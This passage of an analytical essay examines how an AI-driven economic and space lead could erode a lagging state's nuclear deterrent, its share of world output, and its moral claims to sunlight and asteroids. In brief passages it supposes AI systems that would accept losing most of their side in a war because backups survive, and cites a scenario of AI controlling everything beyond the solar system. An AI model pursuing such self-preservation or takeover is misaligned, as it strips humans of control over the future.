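The leader's space industry would be most vulnerable while it still needed parts from Earth. The United States launches most of its rockets from a few sites on the coasts of Florida, California and Texas. Nobody can hide or move a launch pad, and a few conventional missiles could put one out of action for months. But striking the leader's soil would carry a much greater risk of nuclear retaliation than sabotage or an attack in orbit. Shooting down unmanned rockets after they had left the leader's airspace would be less provocative, if the laggard could do it.

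A laggard could benefit from a war that only kept the leader from using space, even if the laggard never reached space itself. Suppose new industry on Earth is worth four times today's wealth, resources in space are worth 95 times, and the leader would otherwise take all of both. A laggard with a fifth of today's wealth would then have 0.2% of the total. If it kept everyone on Earth, it would be no richer, but its share would be 0.2/5, or 4%, which is 20 times as large.

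The laggard would have to keep the leader from launching for as long as both countries existed, or at least until they reached an agreement. The leader could build new launch sites, use those of its allies or launch from ships. It would probably also shoot down the laggard's rockets in return. A laggard with 1% of the world's launch capacity might accept that exchange, since the leader would be giving up 99 times as much.

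Launch sites would stop mattering once the industry in space could make everything it needed. Metzger and colleagues thought this might take a few decades, starting from the Moon, although capable AI could presumably shorten it. The leader could also stockpile parts in advance. If a lunar industry made 99% of its own mass and doubled every eight months, it would grow eightfold in two years and need imports equal to 7% of its starting mass. For an industry of 10,000 tonnes, that is 700 tonnes, or about five Starship loads to low Earth orbit, though getting them to the Moon would take considerably more flights. With that stockpile, the leader could lose every launch site for two years without slowing the industry's growth. If the industry made only 90% of its own mass, the stockpile would have to be 7,000 tonnes, and a threat to the launch sites would be much more serious.

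## Whether the leader's growth would undo deterrence itself

The laggard's territory and government stay safe only while it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy treats that ability as a limit on what even a far richer rival can do, but Davidson expects such a rival's technology to eventually remove the limit. If Davidson is right, the leader could outgrow the laggard peacefully for some years and then disarm it.

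### How a second strike could fail

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani described three ways to undermine a rival's second strike. A state could find and destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry orders to the rival's nuclear forces. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

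AI could help with each of these. American satellites and listening posts already collect more data than analysts can read, and AI could search that data for mobile launchers. It could also look for submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, find flaws in command networks, and help interceptors tell warheads from decoys.

Destroying most of an arsenal is much easier than destroying all of it, however. Suppose an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher. Its chance of destroying every one of them is then:

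| Chance for each launcher | 50 launchers | 100 launchers | 200 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The real odds would be harder to calculate, because a sensor might find all the submarines or, if the laggard had learned to fool it, miss them all. The attacker couldn't be sure beforehand which would happen, because nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's entire arsenal.

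Missile defences could make up for an attack that failed to destroy every warhead. China had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 (Acton and Panda, 2026, *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*), and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. If China could launch all 600, and an attack destroyed 90% of them and defences stopped 90% of the rest, six would still get through. If the attack destroyed 99% and the defences worked equally well, fewer than one would get through on average.

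Strategists disagree about whether six would deter an attack. Winter-Levy says most academics think it would, because even a small fraction of a large arsenal could devastate a country. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Acton and Panda doubt that history can settle the question, since no one has used a nuclear weapon for more than 80 years. A laggard that could destroy only a few cities might still deter an invasion, but its threats over lesser interests would probably be less believable.

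### What a less advanced state could do

Many of the countermeasures that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe are cheap. A government can hang netting over roads, build vehicles that look like missile launchers, or drive its real launchers faster, which enlarges the area an attacker has to search. It can jam sensors at sea or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home than American ones, so their navies can help protect them.

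Attacking the chain of command would not reliably prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. A cyberattack might delay the response, but the attacker could not test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a war.

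The laggard could respond to missile defences by adding decoys or using missiles that manoeuvre in flight. It could also deliver warheads without missiles. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

The laggard could also use AI to hide its weapons. The defence analyst Iskander Rehman suggests in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that large numbers of underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and that AI could insert fake images into an enemy's satellite feed. He expects AI to speed up the old contest between hiding and finding, and the advantage to pass back and forth.

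Some of these measures would make an accidental war more likely. Trucks that drive faster crash more often, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces might rely more on automation or let junior officers decide whether to launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or rules for keeping a human in charge of nuclear decisions.

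### Whether AI advances faster than the laggard adapts

For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether the leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it can, the laggard is vulnerable until it adapts. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to quiet its submarines and the US Navy became good at tracking them. But the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, and the Soviet Union had years to improve its submarines.

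The laggard's warning time matters as much as its technology. Suppose the leader needs three years to build a new surveillance network. If the laggard notices after one year and needs another year to respond, it is ready a year before the network is finished. But if better software gives the leader the same improvement in six months, and the laggard still takes two years to notice and respond, the laggard is exposed for 18 months.

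Software improvements could be very hard to notice. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Rehman doubts that anything similar will reveal the arrival of superintelligence. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside.

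They also give an example of how quickly old assumptions could fail. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, a century of progress at the usual rate would arrive by 2040. Before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensors would be 50 years ahead of the level expected at the end of its service life. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who judges that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. At ten times the usual speed, 20 years of progress in sensing would take two years, so the forecast would hold only if methods of hiding submarines also improved faster.

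Kokotajlo makes a more extreme version of this argument in the comments on the Forethought essay. If everything moved 100 times as fast as normal, he argues, a six-month lead would be like a 50-year lead in military technology. This would give the leader an enormous advantage in battle but might not be enough to disarm a rival. The United States is decades ahead of North Korea in most military technology, yet it cannot be confident of destroying all of North Korea's nuclear weapons.

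Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more doubtful than Winter-Levy that a laggard could keep up. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rivals. That gives the rivals plenty of time to put up netting and build decoys. But Pimpale expects the leader to counter these measures faster than the laggard can invent new ones, at least until the need for physical experiments slows the leader's research.

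*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a lagging state time to develop its own AI and better protect its weapons. China would probably stay safe against the United States because it could use its own AI to protect its arsenal. Russia has many more warheads than China but almost no AI industry, so its arsenal might outlast the economy that supports it. Smaller nuclear states would be easier to disarm.

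Russia's position may be better than this suggests. Pimpale expects Russia to depend on open-weight models several years behind the frontier, but Raschka found the best open-weight model only about three months behind in December 2026. Russia could download such a model and use it to look for weaknesses in its own command networks. Russia would have a much harder time finding enough chips to match the leader's research.

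Governments' beliefs about the speed of AI also matter. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to attack first if it thinks it has time to respond. A laggard that expected to lose its deterrent soon might therefore attack first.

### What a much larger economy could buy

Pimpale's case that a leader could disarm its rivals rests mainly on cost. Pimpale argues that tracking submarines and intercepting large numbers of missiles have always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses an arms race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the laggard still paid $1 million per missile, the leader would win.

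Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much of the cost is desk work. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of what they are now. To make the hardware ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale expects some of that saving, since manufacturing involves a good deal of engineering and expensive components often contain cheap parts. But the hundredfold fall in cost in the interceptor example would probably take an industrial explosion.

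Even very cheap interceptors might cost more than the missiles they stop. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors, because they circle the Earth and only a few are close enough to any one launch. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million, or 160 times the price of the missile in Pimpale's example. The 100,000 space-based interceptors that Pimpale imagines could stop only about 62 such missiles launched together from one place. They might stop the missiles that survived a first strike, but not a large arsenal that the leader had failed to destroy.

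However, a rich enough leader could afford to spend $160 for every dollar the laggard spends. Suppose the laggard spends 1% of its output on new missiles. A leader with an economy 15 times as large would need more than 10% of its output to keep up, but one with an economy 1,000 times as large would need only 0.16%. This is the best argument for Davidson's view, because it does not require the leader to find a cheaper way of stopping missiles. The laggard's shrinking share of world output would eventually put its existing holdings in danger too.

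North Korea has kept its deterrent against rivals with 1,000 times its output. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing a missile defence that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles. The United States could afford this, since it is roughly 0.6% of American output a year. North Korea's deterrent has therefore survived partly because the United States has never tried this hard to overcome it, so its survival is weak evidence about what a much richer leading state would do.

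Money would not quickly remove every limit on weapons production. Acton and Panda say the American nuclear industry struggles even to replace old weapons. It aims to make 80 plutonium warhead cores a year, but its one working plant has recently made fewer than ten a year. American planners generally assign two warheads to each enemy silo, so 100 new Chinese silos would require 200 warheads, or two and a half years of production at the target rate. The United States could draw on nearly 2,000 stored warheads first, and robots might eventually build new factories much faster. But the laggard could meanwhile add silos, submarines or Poseidon-style torpedoes, and the leader would have to counter each separately.

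### Whether a leader in space would have less to lose

One commenter on Davidson's essay thought a leader with most of its industry off Earth would have little to fear from a nuclear attack. The commenter was picturing the United States 50 years after AI's rapid improvement ends, when many Americans would live in space and could destroy the attacker.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that helps test this. An attacker should attempt a disarming strike only if success is worth more than

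V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the attack, π is its chance of success, and D is the damage from retaliation if it fails. The less the leader has to lose, the smaller the gain that would justify attacking.

Suppose the leader would lose 100 units of wealth on Earth if its attack failed. With a 90% chance of success, and ignoring the cost of the attack, the gain would have to exceed about 11 units for attacking to be worthwhile. If the leader moved half of what it valued into space, the threshold would fall to about 5.6. If it instead kept everything on Earth and raised its chance of success to 99%, the threshold would fall to about 1. Better weapons and sensors could therefore weaken deterrence much more than moving half of the leader's wealth into space.

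Building new industry in space would not move anything off Earth. If a leader with 100 units of wealth on Earth added 10,000 in space, a much smaller fraction of its wealth would be at risk, but it would still lose the same 100 units in a nuclear war. The commenter's claim holds only if the people and things the leader cares about leave Earth, or if the leader stops caring about those that remain.

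Moving people into space would be slow. To move 300 million people over 50 years, the United States would have to launch six million a year, or more than 16,000 a day. Children born in space would add to the population there but would not protect people on Earth, where most citizens would probably still live for a long time. The ability to retaliate from space would add little, since the leader can already retaliate from submarines.

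A leader that cared mainly about its AI systems would be much harder to deter. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that backups could restore AIs destroyed in a war, so an AI might accept the loss of 99% of its side if it could rebuild from the rest. The essay's author replied that states that value their civilians are far easier to threaten, but worried that a government might value them less once machines did all the work. Such a government might also take greater risks in disputes over the Moon.

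### What happens to the laggard's share

If the leader could remove the laggard's second-strike capability, it could threaten the laggard's existing holdings as well as take the growth frontier. Outgrowing the laggard peacefully would then be a step toward dominance, and the laggard would keep its territory only as long as the leader allowed it. The leader might well leave it alone. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union in the 1940s, partly because its leaders did not think the public would accept such an attack.

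If the second strike survives, the laggard keeps its territory even as its share shrinks, but how far the share shrinks may affect whether the second strike survives. Suppose again that the laggard starts with a fifth of the world's wealth and that the leader must spend 160 times what the laggard spends on new missiles to cancel them out. If the laggard gets none of the frontier, the leader and its partners become 160 times as rich as the laggard once world wealth has grown about 32-fold, which would take five years at one doubling a year. After that, they could cancel out the missiles without spending a larger fraction of their wealth than the laggard does. If the laggard gets 5% of the frontier, they never become more than 19 times as rich. A laggard could therefore lose most of its share and still protect its territory, but it would probably need at least a small part of the new economy.

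## What a laggard loses when its share falls

Suppose world output grows a hundredfold while the laggard's output only doubles. A laggard that began with 20 units out of 100 ends with 40 out of 10,000, so its share falls from 20% to 0.4%. If its population hasn't changed, its people are twice as rich. If world output doubled every year, this would take less than seven years. The laggard's economy would grow by about 11% a year, roughly as fast as China's in the best years of its boom.

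It seems odd to call such a country irrelevant. The word could mean that other governments can safely ignore it, that its people live badly, or that it has no influence over what happens to most of the world's wealth. Only the last clearly follows from a share of 0.4%. Some nuclear-armed states already have small or shrunken shares, and their history suggests what else a laggard might lose.

### Britain, the Soviet Union and North Korea

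The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated output going back two thousand years in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), using 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. His Soviet figures cover the same territory before and after 1991.

| | 1950 | 1973 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Soviet Union: share of world output | 9.6% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| Former Soviet Union: output per person | $2,841 | $6,059 | $4,626 |
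| Britain: share of world output | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Britain: output per person | $6,939 | $12,025 | $20,127 |
| World: output per person | $2,111 | $4,091 | $6,049 |

Britain tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952. By 2001 its share of world output had halved, but its output per person had nearly tripled. World output per person had also nearly tripled, so the average Briton was about 3.3 times as rich as the average person worldwide at both dates. Britain's share fell because the world's population grew much faster than Britain's. The laggard in the example is worse off in this respect, because its output per person falls relative to the world average in the same proportion as its share.

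Britain kept its home territory, its system of government and its veto on the UN Security Council. It gave up nearly all of its empire, and its share of world manufactured exports fell from about a quarter in 1950 to about a tenth in the 1970s. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States pushed Britain to withdraw its troops from Egypt by refusing to support the pound while investors were selling it. Nuclear weapons cannot stop a run on a currency. Britain's arsenal also failed to deter Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, from invading the Falkland Islands in 1982. Britain won the islands back with ships and aircraft, which it could still afford because its output had kept rising.

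The Soviet Union is a more worrying precedent. In 1991 it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and faced no invasion, but it still broke up into 15 countries. Russia kept about three-quarters of the land and half the people. Historians disagree about how much economic stagnation contributed, compared with nationalism and Gorbachev's reforms. In any case, the arsenal protected the state only from foreign attack, since no government could plausibly threaten a nuclear strike on its own republics for leaving.

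A laggard might have the same weakness if its people could see that life was far better elsewhere, even while their own incomes were rising. East Germany's economy was growing in the 1950s, but nearly three million people left for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop people leaving.

The fall in the Soviet share had little to do with the fall in Soviet living standards. World output more than doubled between 1973 and 2001. If the former Soviet countries had kept their output at its 1973 level, their share would still have dropped from 9.4% to about 4%. Their output fell by about 11%, which explains less than a tenth of the drop in share. Their population also grew by about 16%, so the average person became nearly a quarter poorer.

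Russia's own share has fallen less since then. *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026), using IMF data that also allow for price differences, puts it at 4.9% in 1992 and 3.4% in 2025, while Britain's fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. Russia inherited the Soviet arsenal and the Soviet veto at the UN. When it invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO countries armed Ukraine but did not send troops to fight, partly because they feared nuclear war. So Russia can still deter its rivals from some actions. But the Soviet Union's former allies in Eastern Europe have all joined NATO, Europe stopped buying most of Russia's gas, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves.

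North Korea's share is far smaller than the 0.4% in the example. South Korea's central bank puts the North's output at roughly $30 billion, about the size of Iceland's economy and 0.02% of the world's. The Kim family still rules the country, and other governments can't ignore it. An American president met Kim Jong Un three times in 2018 and 2019 to discuss his weapons. But North Koreans live badly. South Koreans produce about 30 times as much per person, and the arsenal has widened that gap because the UN responded to nuclear and missile tests by banning most of the North's exports.

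### How far these cases reach

Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together at about 1,000 times North Korea's. The first figure is slightly high. In the IMF forecasts that Коваленко cites in *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*, American GDP is $31.8 trillion and Russian GDP is $2.5 trillion, a ratio of just under 13. The second figure is consistent with the central bank's estimate.

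Those forecasts use market exchange rates. Sanyal and colleagues adjust for price differences and put the American economy at only a little over four times the size of Russia's. The lower ratio is a better guide to an arms race, because Russia pays its soldiers and builds its missiles at Russian prices. Russia has therefore resisted American pressure while facing a much smaller economic gap than Winter-Levy's figure suggests.

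North Korea has withstood a far larger gap, but even 1,000 to one is tiny compared with two billion to one, which would be the gap between a leader using the Sun's whole output and a laggard with only the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nobody has experience of politics between states that unequal.

Britain, Russia and North Korea also each had a way to recover, because nobody took an entire frontier from them. Britain lost an empire but joined the European Community and sold its goods there. Russia could drill for gas in its own Arctic and launch its own satellites. If North Korea changed its policies, it could probably grow quickly by copying its neighbours, as China did. A laggard that reached space after the leader had claimed all the sunlight would have no such way to recover.

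### When a smaller share of more is a loss

In the late 1980s and 1990s, political scientists debated whether a state should accept a deal that makes it richer but makes its rival richer still. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that each state has to worry about what its partners might do with their gains, because no world government protects states from one another. He concluded that a state will turn down even a large gain if it expects its partner to gain more.

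Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets out the formula Grieco used:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value of the deal to the state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between the two gains. Grieco assumed that k is above zero even between allies.

In the opening example, the laggard gains 20 and everyone else gains 9,880. U is positive only if k is below about 0.002, so a government that minded the gap even slightly would prefer that nobody had grown.

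Lieshout objects that the formula ignores what will happen if the state refuses the deal. A laggard usually can't stop the leader's growth by refusing to trade with it. Suppose the laggard would gain 20 from a trade, and 20 of the leader's gains also depend on it. If the laggard refused, both sides would lose 20 and the gap would stay the same, so the laggard should trade whatever k is. But if the trade were worth 100 to the leader, refusing would narrow the gap by 80, and a laggard with k above 0.25 should refuse. This is most likely early on, while the leader still needs foreign chips and machines.

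Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that concern for relative gains can prevent two rivals from cooperating, but finds that it matters much less when there are more states. Suppose a deal gives the leader 3 and the laggard 2. If they are the only two states, the laggard falls another 1 behind. With nine other states outside the deal, it still falls another 1 behind the leader but gains 2 on each of the nine.

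A leader could stop the lagging states from uniting by offering each of them access to its AI on terms that greatly favoured the leader but were better than being left out while the others accepted. This would probably work less well on China than on Britain or Russia, because China is so large that its rivalry with the United States is closer to Snidal's case of two states.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face. A state has good reason to fear a rival's larger gain if the rival could later use it to attack. If war would be far too destructive for either side to start, the state can accept the smaller share and still end up richer. Nuclear weapons make war extremely destructive, so a laggard with a secure arsenal has less to fear from a small share than a state without one.

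This reassurance may no longer hold if the share keeps falling. In the opening example, the rest of the world ends up 249 times as rich as the laggard. If stopping a new missile costs 160 times as much as building it, a leader and its partners could afford to keep up with the laggard's missile building once they were 160 times as rich. That happens when the laggard's share drops to about 0.6%. Below that share, the laggard might be much less safe even if it were twice as rich as before.

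In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steven Miller argues that when states divide something fixed, such as territory, every gain is relative because more for one means less for the other, even if good relations bring benefits later. Sunlight and asteroids are fixed in this sense, but new industry is not. A laggard that buys the leader's robots and gets richer hasn't lost anything just because the leader has more robots. But if the leader permanently takes all the sunlight, the laggard can't make up that loss by growing.

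### What share buys and what level buys

A country's level of output mainly pays for welfare, such as food, housing, medicine and energy. It also pays for a basic deterrent, since a submarine costs the same however rich the rival is, and even North Korea can afford nuclear missiles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility of enough material abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. People who lived that well might not care much that their country produced only 0.4% of world output.

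However, the laggard's share affects how rich its people become. If the laggard in the example had kept its fifth of world output, its people would be 100 times as rich as before instead of twice as rich. Even if each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's welfare, they would have had more than six doublings instead of one. Foreigners 249 times as rich could also outbid them for things that stay scarce, such as land and works of art.

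Share matters more directly to a country's power. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models two states that decide how much to arm, and their weapons affect how they settle disputes even if they never fight. A state whose rival can afford far more weapons will probably do worse in such disputes. Each loss can make the next more likely, and Powell lists bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power as one cause of war.

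Powell (1996) argues that the risk of war depends on the mismatch between how power is distributed and how benefits are. When the mismatch is small, a state can't expect to win enough by force to make up for its losses in fighting. The mismatch would be large for a laggard with a nuclear arsenal and only 0.4% of world output. But war would do little to correct it, because a state can't use nuclear weapons to take over the leader's mines and factories.

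The laggard might do better by getting the leader to pay for its cooperation. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two nuclear reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in return for freezing its nuclear programme, although the agreement later collapsed. A very rich leader could be far more generous. In the example, the rest of the world could double the laggard's wealth by giving up 0.4% of its own, but the laggard's share would still be only 0.8%. The leader could therefore make the laggard's people rich at little cost, but restoring the laggard's share would be very expensive.

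A country's share also affects how much say it has in what people eventually do with the universe. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and that how people divide them could shape the future for a very long time. It also describes a peaceful AI takeover in which people have a flourishing, sovereign society on Earth while AI controls everything outside the solar system. Forethought counts this as disempowering humanity, though in a much better way than most. The laggard's people would be in a similar position, with the leader in place of the AI.

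Many governments may not care much about losing share. Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that states know what nuclear war looks like, but have little idea what life would be like if somebody else won the AI race, or whether it would be so bad. A government with a comfortable population and secure borders might accept that uncertainty rather than risk nuclear war.

### Locke's condition

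The laggard could lose most of its share without being wronged, just as a shop can lose customers to a better shop. But the frontier includes resources that nobody made, such as sunlight and asteroids, and philosophers have long disagreed about when a person may take them.

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people can acquire unowned things by working on them. Someone who gathers acorns or ploughs a field doesn't need everyone else's permission, and Locke thought people would have starved if they had waited for it. He set two main limits. The taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and must not take more than they can use before it spoils. A person who drinks from a river wrongs nobody, because plenty of water is left.

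The leader's first solar collectors would easily meet Locke's condition, because if they caught a thousandth of the Sun's light, 99.9% would be left. The leader would clearly break the condition if it caught all the light, and would presumably break it somewhat earlier, when it no longer left the laggard's people a share as good as its own.

Sunlight differs from land, though, because leaving it uncollected today saves none for latecomers. The leader could use all the light until the laggard was ready to build collectors, then move enough of its own collectors out of the way. The laggard would lose nothing by this, so under Locke's condition it would have a complaint mainly if the leader refused to make room. Asteroid metal is different because once the leader has built it into its own machines, the laggard can't use it.

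### Nozick's weaker version

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that a strict reading of Locke's condition would rule out private property altogether. Whoever takes the last piece of land leaves none for the next person, so they had no right to take it. But then the person before them took the last piece that anyone could rightfully take, so the same objection applies, and so on back to the first person.

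Nozick's weaker version lets people take something as long as others are no worse off than if it had stayed free for everyone to use. Others may lose the chance to own it, but they must gain enough in return, for example from cheaper goods. So the owner of a waterhole in the desert can't charge whatever he likes if all the other waterholes have dried up. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals can refuse to sell it, because patients are no worse off than if he had never made it.

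The leader's new industries at home are like the drug, but its collectors and mines are more like the waterhole, because it didn't make the sunlight or the asteroids. Even so, the leader's expansion would probably pass Nozick's test, because the laggard in the example has 40 units of wealth instead of 20 and could hardly claim that it would have been richer if the sunlight had gone unused.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected, in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), that Nozick considers only one alternative, in which the resource stays unowned. Somebody else might have taken it, or everyone might have owned it together. If states had shared the frontier in the example and the laggard had received a fifth, it would have ended with 2,000 units. The leader's expansion leaves the laggard twice as rich as if nobody had touched the frontier, but 98% poorer than if states had shared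 it.

A defender of Nozick could answer that the 2,000 units are imaginary, since nobody would have had them without the leader's technology. This is a good reply if the laggard would never have reached space. But if the laggard would have built its own collectors five years later, the reply is poor, because the leader has deprived it of something it would have had. The laggard's moral complaint is therefore stronger when it is closer behind the leader.

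### The claim that unowned resources belong to everyone

Left-libertarians accept Nozick's view that people own themselves and their work, but deny that the first person to reach a natural resource may keep all its value. Hillel Steiner argues in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources, so anyone who takes more owes the others compensation. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), would adjust the shares so that everyone has an equally good opportunity for a good life.

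Under Steiner's view, the leader could mine materials and collect sunlight, and keep the value of its own machines and inventions, but it would have to pay for the raw resources. Suppose the raw resources account for a tenth of the 9,900 units of new wealth in the example. A laggard with a fifth of the world's people would be owed 198 units. It would then have 238, almost 12 times what it started with, but only 2.4% of the world's wealth. If the raw resources accounted for a hundredth, it would be owed about 20 units and have a share of 0.6%. Locke thought that labour might account for 99 hundredths of the value of most useful things, which would leave a hundredth for raw resources.

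The payments would be due to people, whatever their governments had done. In North Korea, though, money paid to the state might never reach the population. The payments would do little for Russia, which would get a larger share if states divided the resources by output. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, Russia has 1.5% of the world's people but 2.3% of its output at market exchange rates.

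An argument by the economist Israel Kirzner would help the leader. He argued that a resource nobody knows how to use is worthless, so the person who discovers its use has in effect created it and may keep it. This is fairly persuasive for a mineral deposit that nobody else would have found, but everybody already knows about the Sun. The leader would have discovered a way to use sunlight, and others could pay for that method without giving up their claim to the light.

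### Expanding and shutting others out

These theories are fairly lenient toward a leader that only expands. Suppose it builds in empty places, lets anyone else do the same, and makes room for them when they come. Nozick would let it keep what it had taken. Locke's condition is satisfied as long as enough is left for others, and a left-libertarian would ask the leader to pay for the raw resources but not to stop expanding. None of these theories gives grounds for calling the expansion coercion of the laggard, because the leader has made no threat.

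But a leader can wrong others without coercing them. If it used up the best asteroids before anyone else arrived and offered nothing in return, the others would have a fair complaint, as neighbours would against a farmer who drained a shared well overnight.

The leader gets closer to coercion when it claims a permanent right to what it has taken. Immanuel Kant pointed out that a person who claims an unowned thing imposes a duty on everyone else to keep off it, without their agreement. He thought such claims could only be provisional until a common legal authority settled them. Space has no such authority, and the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming sovereignty there. The laggard could reasonably respect the leader's working machines and still deny that it has any right to the empty orbits around them.

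Shooting down the laggard's rockets, or threatening to, is clearly coercive. Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers partly by whether they make the other person worse off than in the normal or expected course of events. Every state can now launch rockets, so ordering the laggard to stay on Earth or lose its rockets is a threat. Refusing to carry the laggard's cargo is not a threat, because the laggard never had a right to use the leader's rockets.

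Shutting others out also fails Nozick's test for taking unowned things, unless the leader compensates them. The laggard was free to use the sunlight and now can't, and the leader's inventions don't justify this if the laggard has its own. If the laggard would otherwise have collected a fifth of the frontier, the leader would owe it about 1,960 units, nearly the full value of what it kept the laggard from taking.
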